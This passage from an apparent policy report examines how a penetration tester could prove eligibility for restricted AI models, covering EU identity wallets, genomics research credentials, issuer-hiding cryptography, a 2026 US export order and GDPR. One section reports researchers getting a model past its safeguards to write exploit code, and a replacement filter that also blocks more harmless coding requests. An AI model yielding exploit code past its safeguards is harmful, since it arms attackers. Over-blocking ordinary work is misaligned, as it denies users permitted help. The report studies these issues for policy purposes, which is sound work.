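| Trusted list | National lists, linked from a signed EU list | Government register of certified services | List of states' signing keys from AAMVA, the licensing authorities' association |
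| Audit | Accredited bodies certify wallets and audit qualified issuers | Accredited bodies certify services | Agencies assess services, and private bodies offer certification |
| Liability | Partly in law, which presumes a qualified issuer at fault | Mainly contracts | Mainly contracts |
| Revocation | States must suspend a compromised wallet | Government can remove a service from the register | Licence data expires and the phone fetches a new copy |

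The EU has the most complete arrangement for using credentials across borders. Under its rules on notifying the European Commission about wallets, each state is expected to describe who supervises its wallet, who is liable for it and how the state would suspend or revoke a compromised part. The Commission then publishes a machine-readable list of certified wallets.

The British register and the American list of keys help a foreign verifier much less. AAMVA's list lets a shop or an agency confirm that a licence came from, say, Maryland, but not that its holder can test a network. None of the three frameworks defines a security researcher.

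### The EU wallet in December 2026

Member states have until 24 December 2026 to provide a wallet. In September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that three of the 27 had done so. *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption*, a tracker run by the wallet company iGrant.io, also listed three wallets in production on 26 October: Denmark's, France's and Italy's. None of the three had yet been notified to the EU, and the Danish app lacked some of the required functions.

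Romania may be the fourth country where people can install a wallet. Liang (2026), in *Europe’s digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout*, reported in early September that Romania had launched an app called ROWallet. However, no wallet appears to have full EU approval. A Latvian official said in early December that practically no country would meet the deadline and that the Commission was still working on the certification requirements, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026).

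Certification has been the slow part. According to slides from Sweden's Agency for Digital Government (2026), only Austria had notified a certification scheme by February, and countries were designing their wallets and the tests for them at the same time. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is preparing a European scheme to replace the national ones.

Wallets from one country also have to work with services in another. Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* reports that in a round of 671 tests, participants' systems passed 74% of the tests against one another but only 44% of those against the EU's reference software. Similarly, the Luxembourg government (2025) reports that cross-border use proved "achievable but fragile" in a large pilot called POTENTIAL. The third version of the wallet's technical framework now includes shared test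 cases (Biometric Update, *Conformance framework for EU Digital Identity Wallets arrives with ARF v3.0*), so later rounds should go better.

The EU's digital identity wallet can hold diplomas and professional qualifications as well as an identity card, according to *The European Digital Identity Framework*, a summary by the law firm Kennedys. An issuer still has to sign each one. EU law requires member states to let approved issuers check professional qualifications against public registers, which helps physicians. A penetration tester's exam result is in a private company's database, so that company would have to issue the document itself or agree to confirm results for an approved issuer.

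On request, a wallet must create a pseudonym that is specific to one verifier. An AI provider could not rely on this pseudonym to enforce a ban, because a banned tester could delete it and get another the same day, and Porcelli notes that nothing in the current specification ties the pseudonym to the identity document shown with it.

**Registration.** From 24 December, a verifier must register and hold an access certificate before requesting any data from a wallet. Estonia's information system authority (RIA) expects the first version of its register only around the turn of the year, according to its *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*. An AI company could avoid registering if an independent issuer read the wallet and gave the tester a separate credential. In the EU's age-verification system, a provider similarly checks the user's age once and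 issues a batch of proofs, and websites that accept the proofs need not register. Porcelli interprets the rules as allowing the same for other tokens, though no court or regulator has confirmed this.

### What became of the cryptographers' complaint

In 2024 a group of cryptographers told the Commission that the wallet's design would let others link a person's uses of it. The wallet relies on salted hashes, and even with single-use copies of a credential, an issuer and a verifier can link those uses by pooling their records. The cryptographers recommended anonymous credentials instead.

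*Anonymous Credentials for the EUDI Wallet* (Flamini, Lehmann and Zacharakis, 2026) quotes the requirement in EU law for techniques that ensure unlinkability. The requirement applies where a service doesn't need to identify the user, as when a provider only wants to know whether someone is eligible.

One practical objection was that the secure chips in phones can't run the newer signature methods. In response, *Follow-up to Cryptographers' Feedback on the EUDI ARF* (2024) describes ways to combine anonymous credentials with phones' existing hardware. The Commission has since published two specifications for zero-knowledge proofs. One allows Longfellow, which works on existing documents, and the other uses BBS-type signatures.

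So far this has changed little for users. Porcelli found that the reference wallet's software library offers Longfellow as an option, documented only for face-to-face use, and that the reference app leaves it switched off. Moro (2026) observes that the framework still defaults to formats without true unlinkability. *TechDispatch #3/2025* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), recommends anonymous credentials to guard against linking but acknowledges that few systems have adopted them. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reported that digital rights groups were still warning in September that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track.

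The Commission has therefore formally accepted the complaint, and a state that wants to fix the problem has a specification to follow. Until a state fixes it, a tester's privacy when using her wallet directly at an AI company would depend on the issuer and the company not comparing records.

### How genomics researchers carry their status abroad

Genomics had a similar problem years earlier. A geneticist in Helsinki may need patient data held in Britain or the US, and the institution holding it must verify that she is a genuine researcher with permission to see it. Two systems now handle much of this verification.

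eduGAIN connects university logins. The European research network organisation GÉANT runs it, and it joins about 80 national federations, which between them cover thousands of universities and research services. Each federation registers its universities and publishes their login addresses and public keys in a signed file. eduGAIN combines these files into one and signs the result, so a service in one country can recognise a university in another without a contract between them.

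When the geneticist visits a foreign service, it sends her to the login page of her own university in Finland. The university checks her password without sharing it with the service, then returns a signed statement. The statement might include an affiliation such as "faculty" followed by the university's internet domain.

The universities share a vocabulary for affiliations, but "faculty" and "staff" don't cover the same people everywhere. A common assurance framework grades identity checks and lets a university declare whether it updates an affiliation within a month or within a day after someone leaves. Another set of rules requires members to name a security contact and help with incidents that cross institutions. Some universities still send so few attributes that the service turns the researcher away after a successful login.

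GA4GH Passports build on such logins. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, an international standards body, approved the first version in 2019. A Passport is a bundle of signed statements called visas, of five standard types:

- the holder's affiliation and role
- her status as a genuine researcher
- her acceptance of a set of terms
- permission to use a particular dataset
- a link between two of her accounts

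Each visa records its type and value, the organisation behind it, the date of the assertion and who made it. The last field shows whether the claim came from the researcher, a peer, a computer system, an institution's signing official or a data access committee. This grades professional evidence, which national identity scales do not do. The value of a researcher-status visa is a web address that leads to the definition the issuer applied.

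To use her Passport, the geneticist logs in through a service called a broker, which collects her visas from the bodies that issued them. The data holder's software, called a clearinghouse, checks the visas' signatures and expiry dates, then grants or refuses access. If a committee in one country has approved her for a dataset, a computing service elsewhere can act on that decision without repeating the review. The US National Institutes of Health uses Passports in its login service for researchers, and Europe's life-science login service issues them.

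The European service has offered two routes to researcher status. An applicant's university can report that she is faculty, or someone who already has the status can vouch for her. The second route helps people whose university sends no useful attributes, and it would suit freelancers.

The Passport standard sets the format of a visa, but each clearinghouse still decides which issuers' visas to accept. Passports therefore help more with agreeing on what a credential means than with maintaining a list of trusted issuers, which eduGAIN does better.

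Neither system makes the researcher anonymous. A Passport contains stable identifiers, usually names her institution and can link her accounts by design. The broker sees which services she visits. eduGAIN can give a service a pseudonym instead of her name, but her university still handles every login and can trace the pseudonym back to her. Identifying the researcher suits genomics, where a named scientist typically signs an agreement before receiving patient data. An AI scheme could copy the visa's fields and the signed list of issuers, then have an issuer check the visas once and give the holder an anonymous credential.

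### Hiding which issuer signed

An anonymous credential normally reveals its issuer, because the provider needs the issuer's public key to check it. This can undo much of the anonymity, since a credential from a Portuguese issuer could narrow the tester's anonymity set as much as disclosing that she lives in Portugal would.

Issuer hiding closes this gap by letting the tester prove that some issuer on the trusted list signed her credential, without revealing which one. Plain BBS can't do this. Her disguised pair of points $(A', B')$ passes the check $e(A', W) = e(B', P_2)$ only with her own issuer's key $W$, so the provider could identify her issuer by trying every key on the list.

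A direct solution extends the method for proving "$C$ or $V$", the exam or the vulnerabilities. Her software sends one pair for each issuer, using her real credential for her own issuer. For each of the others, it takes a valid pair that the issuer has published and multiplies both halves by a random number. It then splits the provider's challenge across all the proofs and fakes every proof except the one for her own issuer. With 30 issuers and about 600 bytes for each proof, she sends roughly 18 kilobytes and the provider does 30 times the checking, which is practical but would become awkward with 3,000 issuers.

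In 2021 Jan Bobolz and four other cryptographers proposed a method in which the work of proving doesn't grow with the list of accepted issuers. The verifier signs the public key of each issuer it accepts. The holder then proves that an issuer signed her credential and that the verifier signed that issuer's key, without revealing the key or either signature. The version they built uses a different signature scheme from BBS, so issuers would have to adopt that scheme.

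Systems that prove statements about existing documents can add a similar check. The operator arranges the issuers' keys in a tree of hashes, and the holder proves that her issuer's key is in it. For 32 issuers, the path through the tree has five steps, which adds about ten blocks of SHA-256 hashing to the 30 that a mobile driving licence already needs. According to Porcelli, the MoLE draft behind Mozilla's proposal describes a proof that a wallet document comes from "an accepted set of issuers".

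The rest of the credential must not reveal the issuer. If only the Portuguese issuer lets credentials expire on a Friday, the expiry date identifies it. A separate status list for each issuer would also identify the issuer, which is another reason for daily expiry. A dishonest provider could also show the tester a list with only Portuguese issuers and see whether she gets in. Her software should therefore accept only the list that the scheme publishes for everyone.

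The main objection is that issuer hiding protects bad issuers as well as honest holders. Suppose one of the 30 issuers starts selling credentials. The provider sees more misuse but can't tell which issuer the offenders' credentials came from, so it can't suspend that issuer or apply extra checks to its holders. It might have to choose between tolerating the misuse and shutting everyone out.

Escrow can soften this if the tester sends two encrypted values in each session, one with her reference number and one with only her issuer's number. After a confirmed attack, the escrow holders could open the issuer's number first. If several attacks lead to the same issuer, the operator can audit that issuer and remove its key, so that people with its credentials can no longer produce a valid proof. The provider would learn the country of a few offenders, while honest users would stay hidden.

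A scheme with three issuers doesn't need to hide which one issued a credential, because hiding one among three adds little privacy and the operator will want to see how each issuer performs. Hiding the issuer becomes worthwhile once several countries have issuers and some have few holders. Even then, it adds little if the law requires the provider to learn the user's nationality.

### Where the tester's application fails today

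The tester in Portugal would have to get through all six steps before a US provider could accept her credential.

| Step | What she needs | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance level | A check in Portugal that the provider accepts | Technically possible, but Anthropic refuses digital identity documents |
| Meaning | A shared definition of an eligible tester | None of the three official frameworks has one |
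| Trusted list | A listed issuer for security professionals | Official lists cover identity services and driving licences, not this role |
| Audit | Someone who examines how that issuer decides | No official auditor covers the professional check |
| Liability | A party that answers for a careless approval | Would need a new contract |
| Revocation | Prompt notice if her exam result is cancelled | The tools exist, but no framework obliges the examining body to report to an issuer |

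Her first problem is getting a wallet. Portugal's was still in a closed pilot this autumn, and The Portugal News' *European Digital Identity Wallet set to launch in 2027* (2026) gives next year as the launch date. Even then, she may not be able to get one. RIA describes the duty to provide wallets as covering citizens and residents, but Intesi Group's *EUDI Wallets*, a vendor's guide, says that only some countries include residents and that a wallet has to come from the state that provides the holder's identity. Portugal gives its citizen card to Brazilians who have a special equal-rights status under a treaty between the two countries, so that may be her best route.

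She doesn't strictly need the wallet, because an independent issuer could check her Brazilian passport directly. The more serious failures are in the middle of the table, where no institution has taken on the work, and better cryptography wouldn't fix them.

A pilot could begin with one provider and one issuer, which would be the only entry on the trusted list. Their contract would state the eligibility rule, let the provider audit the issuer, and set the issuer's liability and a deadline for reporting withdrawn credentials. The pilot could start before any government acts, and a second provider could join later on the same terms.

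### People with no accepted issuer

A security researcher in a country without an accepted issuer could not get access, however skilled. Some countries will have no organisation that can pass an audit. In others, the only possible issuer will be a government that other countries distrust, perhaps because it might approve its own intelligence officers and reject its critics.

The remedy is to let issuers serve applicants from anywhere. Identity is the easier part to check, because more than a hundred countries issue passports with signed chips, and border agencies already exchange the keys for verifying them through ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. Issuers can also check professional evidence across borders, since several offensive-security exams take place online and credits for finding vulnerabilities are public wherever the finder lives. An issuer in Portugal could apply the same eligibility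 rule to a researcher in Bolivia as to one in Lisbon.

Distance makes checks weaker. A foreign issuer may be unable to recognise a forged company record, read the language or search criminal records. In such cases it should record a lower assurance level instead of refusing the applicant, and a provider could accept that level for defensive work first. The fee also matters, because an amount that a consultant in London would hardly notice may be a month's income elsewhere.

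Vouching, as in the European genomics service, could help people who have neither passed an exam nor earned public credits. But it is easy to abuse, because one dishonest member can admit ten friends who each admit ten more. A scheme could let each member vouch for only two people a year and bar the people they admit from vouching until they have qualified by exam or published work.

People without a valid passport are the hardest to include. Refugees and exiles may be unable to renew one, and some have good reason to study the software their former government uses against them. An issuer could accept a refugee travel document, which many host countries issue with a chip, as they do passports. If an applicant has no recognised document, the issuer can't rule out a second application under another name, so it would have to limit what the credential unlocks and rely on people who know the applicant.

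## Export controls, sanctions and data-protection law

A US provider could accept the tester's credential and still have to refuse her access because of her nationality. For 18 days in June 2026, US export controls barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. Export and sanctions rules push a provider to identify its users, while European data-protection law limits what it may collect about them.

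### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for organisations that secure critical software.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is informed" letter, which the department can use to impose a licence requirement on a single company. The letter required Anthropic to have a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), Anthropic had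 90 minutes to comply.

Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. It explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code that exploited one of them. According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the government argued that this amounted to a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic answered that every other model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Officials may also have acted because they suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to one unnamed person cited by Albergotti (2026) in *White House’s export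 limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*.

On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day with a new filter. The filter blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also stops harmless coding requests more often.

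Lifting the controls left open whether the department had the power to restrict remote access to software under export law. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had taken the view that remote use of software is not an export. A bill to extend export controls to remote access passed the House of Representatives in January 2026, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the department lacked that power. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the department had no such power.

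### Who kept access

Some of the roughly 200 organisations in Project Glasswing kept using Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Mythos that the order apparently didn't cover. According to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026), the security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco both confirmed this. They kept access because of the version they had been given, since nobody had checked their staff's nationality.

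ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was still negotiating for access, so Constantin's description of it as also cut off is misleading. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* reports that Anthropic had offered ENISA a place in Glasswing and that they had arranged their June meeting before the order. The trade publication Techzine dates the offer to late May and describes months of argument over the terms, so the order was only one cause of the delay. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). It is allowed to use the model only for defence.

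Reports also differ on which of Anthropic's own staff the order covered. Fortune (2026) wrote that it applied to all "non-citizen employees", and Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, that only "US nationals" could have access. But Mayer Brown gives the letter's term as "foreign person", which US export regulations define to exclude citizens, permanent residents (green-card holders) and people with refugee status or asylum. Rozenshtein likewise treats permanent residents as unaffected by such a control, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* reports that one of the company's founders was exempt because he has a green card. The order therefore very probably covered only staff who are foreign persons under the regulations.

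Other foreign staff had to wait until 26 June, when the department exempted them for Mythos 5. Its letter didn't mention Fable 5, so for four days Anthropic's foreign engineers could legally use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, the version with more safeguards.

### Could a proof of nationality have kept the models running?

Suppose that on 12 June Anthropic's software had been able to check zero-knowledge proofs of nationality made from users' passports.

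The computing would have been manageable. If 100 million people had tried to prove their nationality within the 90 minutes, Anthropic would have received about 18,500 proofs a second. At the speed of Microsoft's Vega, about 430 processors could have kept up. The main delay would have come from the users, who would each have had to notice a message, find a passport and scan its chip when it was Friday evening in Washington.

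Enrolment therefore had to happen before the order. But if users had already enrolled, an ordinary identity check would have worked just as quickly, because Anthropic's contractor could have recorded their nationality when it photographed their passports. With zero-knowledge proofs, Anthropic would not have needed to hold a list of its users' citizenships. HSF Kramer notes that the company changed its privacy policy after the order so that it could collect citizenship information.

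Passports also can't identify everyone the order allowed to use the models. It allowed permanent residents, but their passports are foreign, and green cards don't have the signed chip that passports do. Only about half of Americans have a passport. A complete system would need an issuer that could check several kinds of document and sign one attribute, "not a foreign person under US export rules".

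Company accounts are harder still, because the person who signs in may not be the only one using the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns customers that foreign employees and contractors might reach a controlled model indirectly, through internal tools or autonomous agents that send requests on their behalf. Nobody is present to scan a passport when a program calls the model. If an American engineer starts the job and a colleague in Toronto reads the results, a valid proof at sign-in doesn't show whether the company has complied. The company would have to control who sees the output and accept contractual responsibility for doing so.

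Dual nationals would have been easy to handle under this order. Someone with American and Brazilian citizenship isn't a foreign person, so she could have shown her American passport. Dual nationals are harder to handle under rules aimed at particular countries, because they can show whichever passport passes. For a foreigner in the United States, the export regulations use the most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, but a Canadian passport doesn't show whether its holder has since become a Russian citizen.

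The US Commerce Department would also want a record. It could recheck the mathematical proofs and confirm that someone with a valid US passport had opened each session, but it couldn't question that person or find out whether the passport was borrowed. There appears to be no official guidance on whether such proofs would be enough. A company can owe a civil penalty for an unlicensed export even if it was deceived, so a cautious lawyer would probably have told Anthropic to switch the models off anyway.

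At best, a proof of nationality could have kept Fable 5 available to individual Americans who had enrolled in advance. It would not have helped the tester in Portugal and might have made her position worse. The government has a strong reason to quickly end an order that also locks out American customers. If providers could exclude only foreigners, a future order might last much longer.

Two weeks later, a credential proving the user's employer would have been more useful. The 26 June exemption covered approved organisations and their foreign employees, so access depended on where a user worked, regardless of nationality. An approved organisation could have signed this credential for its own staff.

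### The argument over allied defenders

*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues from the episode that access to the best models is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that the United States has shown it can withdraw that access from allies within days. Few countries can build such models themselves, because the US and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI and a single training run may cost over a billion dollars by 2027.

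The paper proposes that governments publish their criteria for restricting a model and help AI companies build access schemes in advance. National cybersecurity agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and incident responders in allied states would then keep access even when the public lost it. The paper cites satellite navigation as a historical warning, since the United States could deny other countries its GPS signal in a crisis, and Europe paid for its own system despite decades of alliance.

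The security case for restriction starts with the model's capabilities, which Anthropic itself rates above those of all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting flaws in the case of Mythos 5. An attack can do lasting harm, while a government can restore access later, so it is reasonable to restrict access before every fact is settled. Each additional organisation with access also gives intruders another place where they could steal a login, and the provider may struggle to judge a foreign organisation's security.

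Open models weaken this case but don't defeat it. In July, British and American government testers had Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, attempt a simulated attack on a company network. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. They also report that it finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the best closed models finished six or seven times. Both attackers and defenders would therefore have lost real capability if they had been denied access to Mythos. Newer open models have come out since, so the gap may have changed.

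More than 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the June order, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) reported that they argued the order could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* suggests that the order applied to foreigners mainly because export control was the only legal tool immediately available. That is plausible, and it helps explain why the order matched the danger so poorly. It would have cut off an incident responder at a French hospital but not the ransomware attackers Ryan Goldberg and Kevin Martin, who were American.

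Woodward and Rogoyski concede that June could be an aberration, but expect a government that has used such a power once to use it again. Their proposal for allied defenders is the better policy if someone can check who those defenders are, and credentials could help with that. The exemption has to exist in law first, because otherwise proof that someone is an incident responder in an allied country is useless.

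### Laws that push providers to ask for names

The June order was unusual, but other US rules apply all the time.

Giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The rule was written for things like chip designs, and under it an employer may need a licence to show a file to a foreign employee in the same office. Whether a model's answers count as controlled technology is disputed. Rozenshtein thinks the definition arguably covers answers that would help someone develop attack tools. If it does, a provider has to know each user's citizenship and immigration status as well as their location.

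**Sanctions.** The US Treasury publishes a list of people and organisations that Americans may not deal with, and separate embargoes cover places such as Iran and North Korea. A company can be penalised for unknowingly serving a listed person, so most companies screen their customers even though the law doesn't require it. Matching someone against the list requires a name and usually a date of birth.

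The issuer could check users against sanctions lists instead of the provider. In a scheme with daily credentials, it could screen all its holders each night and sign "screened today, no match" for those who pass, so the provider would learn the result without the name. If the issuer missed someone, the provider would still have broken the law, and a contract could only entitle it to reimbursement from the issuer. For the embargoes, any relay that hides a user's network address should still pass on the user's country to the provider.

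Exporters must generally keep records for five years, and since March 2025 the US Treasury has required ten years for transactions under its sanctions rules. The provider could keep the session record and the issuer the matching name, and identity escrow would link the two. The issuer could delete the passport image soon after the check, but it would have to keep the name and the screening result. A list of everyone who has used an exploit-writing model would therefore exist for up to ten years, even if the provider never held it.

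Anthropic reviews applications for its highest tier, Specialized Access, together with the US government. OpenAI has taken a similar step for some releases. In June, according to Mayer Brown, it began a launch with a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. An anonymous credential can't satisfy a reviewer who must decide whether a particular organisation should have access. The review could cover only the organisation, which could then vouch for its own staff. If officials also want to know who the individual users are, a European company has to consider whether it may lawfully send their details to a foreign government.

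### What European law allows them to collect

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers a US company that offers its service to people in the EU. It protects the tester because she is in Portugal, regardless of her Brazilian nationality.

The GDPR's principle of data minimisation limits a company to the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. If a company only needs to know whether someone is qualified to test networks, and a credential can prove that, the company will find it harder to justify demanding a passport. It may also need the person's name to comply with US sanctions. But a US legal duty doesn't count as a "legal obligation" under the GDPR, which recognises only duties in EU or member-state law. The company would have to rely on another legal ground, most likely its legitimate interests, and show that they outweigh the user's.

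The selfie is subject to stricter rules. A photograph becomes biometric data in the legal sense only when software measures the face to identify someone. The GDPR prohibits such processing unless an exception applies, usually explicit consent. Consent must be freely given, which is doubtful if people who refuse lose access to a tool they need for work. An issuer should therefore offer another route, such as showing the passport to a person at an office.

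Under a separate article of the GDPR, a private company may process criminal records only under official control or where EU or national law specifically allows it. Anthropic asks organisations in its Red Team tier to attest that they have background checks, but a European firm may be unable to run the kind of check an American firm would.

The GDPR sets further conditions on transferring personal data abroad. EU regulators don't count it as a transfer when a person uploads her own passport directly to a US company, though the rest of the GDPR still applies. It is a transfer if a Portuguese issuer, or the provider's subsidiary in Ireland, sends the passport on to California. Many US companies receive such transfers under an agreement called the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The EU's highest court struck down its two predecessors, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of US surveillance. A lower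 EU court upheld the current one in September 2025, and the challenger appealed. If the court struck down this framework too, the tester's identity check wouldn't be affected as long as the issuer kept her passport in Portugal and she presented only a proof, but her prompts still could be.

### Why a pseudonym is usually still personal data

Replacing a user's name with a label such as "user 7741" usually doesn't take a provider's records outside the GDPR. The regulation covers data about anyone who can be identified by means reasonably likely to be used, including with information that somebody else holds.

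In a 2016 case about visitors to German government websites, the EU's highest court held that a dynamic IP address could be personal data for the website's operator. The operator couldn't identify the visitor on its own, but it had legal means of getting the name from the internet company, for example after an attack. Identity escrow is designed to give the provider a similar lawful way to obtain a name in serious cases, so the pseudonym is very likely personal data in the provider's hands.

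The court qualified this in September 2025, holding that pseudonymised data isn't automatically personal for every recipient. A company with no realistic way to identify the people may be able to treat the data as anonymous. That might apply to a provider that recorded only that someone had presented a valid proof at 2 pm. It probably wouldn't apply to one that stores 30 days of prompts beside the pseudonym, since the prompts can identify the tester.

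The provider therefore still has to protect the records, explain their purpose and answer requests to see them. A user can make such a request without giving her name by proving that she holds the secret behind her pseudonym. The GDPR counts pseudonymisation as a safeguard, so the design makes it easier to comply but doesn't remove these duties.

### Duties to report a vulnerability

A researcher may have legal duties that her credential doesn't change. Rules that China introduced in 2021 require makers of network products to report flaws in them to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them. The rules only encourage individual researchers to report what they find, but they forbid giving unpublished flaws to foreign organisations or people other than the product's maker. A researcher in China who pasted such a flaw into an American model could break that rule. Hiding her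 name from the provider wouldn't hide the request from anyone monitoring her connection.

Under the rule, a Chinese manufacturer whose security team used a restricted model to find a flaw in its own product would have to report the flaw to the state within two days, possibly before customers had a fix. Outside analysts believe that such reports also reach Chinese intelligence. A provider may therefore have a fair reason to ask where an applicant's employer is based, which is more relevant than where the applicant was born.

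European law is narrower. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting. In December 2025, Portugal changed its cybercrime law to protect good-faith researchers from prosecution if they meet conditions that include promptly reporting what they find to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre. A tester who relies on that protection may have to give the authorities both her name and the flaw, even if she kept the two separate at the AI company.

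### When a court wants the name

Escrow holders can publish a strict standard for revealing a user's name, but a court doesn't have to follow it. US law can compel an American provider to hand over data it controls, even when the servers are abroad. A provider that holds only a pseudonym, encrypted identity values and some prompts can hand over only those. To identify the user, investigators must then go to the issuer and to three of the five people or bodies that hold shares of the decryption key.

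How hard that is depends on where the holders are. An American judge can order an American holder to cooperate, but for a holder in Portugal would normally have to ask the Portuguese authorities for help under a treaty, which can take months. The GDPR supports this route, because a foreign court's order isn't by itself a valid reason to send personal data out of the EU. Within the EU, prosecutors have been able since August 2026 to order many kinds of online service in another member state to produce data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. It isn't clear whether an escrow holder would count as such a service. A careful designer would assume that it might, and place at most two of the five holders in the EU and at most two in the United States.

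Courts can also forbid a company from telling a user that their name has been opened, so the holders' published count of opened names may be late or incomplete. Courts can override a provider's promise to delete data, but they can't order it to preserve a passport it never received. In May 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The duty lasted until September.

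### What the tester would have to show

The tester would have lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June, whatever credential she had. The exemption two weeks later covered the foreign employees of approved US organisations, but a freelancer working for one of them couldn't have been sure she counted as an employee. Her access would have returned on 1 July with everyone else's.

Now that the order has been lifted, she doesn't need to reveal her nationality to use Fable 5. A Portuguese issuer could check her passport, screen her name each night and sign two attributes for her to show, one confirming that she is eligible and the other that she passed today's sanctions check. The same credential could contain a hidden attribute for her status under US export rules. If a new order required that status, her software could reveal only "yes" or "no" instead of "Brazil", which might identify her among the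 few testers living in Portugal. The software should refuse to reveal the attribute unless the scheme's operator has published the order that requires it, so that providers don't ask for it out of habit.

She also has legal duties. If a client's logs contain its customers' names, she is handling personal data, and sending the logs to a US model may be a transfer that the client has to approve. Her contract should name the AI provider and say which data she may send and who reports any flaw she finds. The provider does not need to know who she is for any of this, although a contract that names them both gives an investigator another way to connect them.

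## Comparing designs by verification strength and privacy

The Brazilian penetration tester in Portugal could get access to a US provider's restricted model in several ways, and most complete schemes resemble one of four designs.

Anthropic and OpenAI now offer named accounts, which let the provider know who a professional is. With an escrowed pseudonym, an independent verifier keeps her name and tells the provider only that, for example, user 7741 is eligible. With an anonymous credential, she proves her eligibility under a different pseudonym at each provider, and the issuer can't match those pseudonyms to her. Unlinkable tokens let her prove eligibility without any pseudonym.

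| | Named account | Escrowed pseudonym | Anonymous credential | Unlinkable tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False admissions | Depend on the provider's checks | Depend on the verifier's checks | Depend on the issuer's checks, and lending is harder to notice | Depend on the issuer's checks, and a token is easy to give away |
| False refusals | People the provider can't check, or who won't send it a passport | People the verifier can't check | People the issuer can't check, or who lack a suitable device | People the issuer can't check |
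| Who can learn the name | The provider and its contractor | The verifier, at any time | Nobody from the pseudonym alone, unless the scheme adds escrow | Nobody from a token alone |
| Bans | By name | By pseudonym, and the verifier can refuse to issue a new one | By pseudonym, while the holder's secret stays the same | The provider can only end the session |
| Linking of sessions | Within a provider, and between providers that compare names | Within a provider, and between providers if the verifier helps | Within a provider | None |
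| Legal compliance | Easiest for sanctions and export rules, hardest to justify under data minimisation | The verifier screens names and answers court orders | The issuer screens names, but regulators haven't said whether that is enough | As for the anonymous credential, but investigators can't trace a session |
| Cost | Cheap to start, with passports to protect | The verifier's fees | The issuer's fees, new software and outside testing | The issuer's fees and more undetected misuse |

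The designs differ mainly in what the provider can do after letting someone in. Whom they let in depends on the evidence someone checks at enrolment, so it varies little between designs. Unlinkable tokens give the provider too little control over a model that writes exploits, because it would have to readmit an attacker it had caught the day before. They would suit a defensive tier where one bad session does little harm.

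The escrowed pseudonym is the easiest replacement for a named account, because it needs a contract but no new cryptography. However, one organisation keeps the names beside the pseudonyms, so a single theft or bribe could expose everyone. An anonymous credential avoids creating that list, and if the scheme adds escrow split among five organisations, investigators can still recover a name in a serious case. That combination is the best of these options for exploit writing, but few people have run the software in production. A pilot could start with the escrowed pseudonym and switch to the combination later, since both can use the same eligibility rule and checks.

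### What a stricter check costs honest applicants

The following calculation is illustrative, and its numbers don't come from any real programme. Of 10,000 applicants, 100 are malicious.

| | Malicious people admitted (of 100) | Honest people admitted (of 9,900) | Malicious share of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check alone | 60 | 9,603 | 0.62% |
| Identity check and professional evidence | 20 | 7,920 | 0.25% |

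Asking for professional evidence stops 40 more malicious applicants but turns away 1,683 more honest ones, or about 42 for each extra attacker stopped. The check is worthwhile if admitting one attacker does more harm than refusing 42 professionals. If a refusal costs a tester $10,000 of work, 42 refusals cost $420,000. That is less than the roughly $1.2 million that the ransomware attackers Ryan Goldberg and Kevin Martin extorted from one company, so the check might be justified for a tier that unlocks exploit writing, though probably not for one that only helps people read malware logs.

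The result depends heavily on how many applicants are malicious, which nobody knows. If 10 were malicious instead of 100 and the pass rates stayed the same, the professional check would refuse about 425 honest people for each attacker it stopped.

### Measured errors in identity checks

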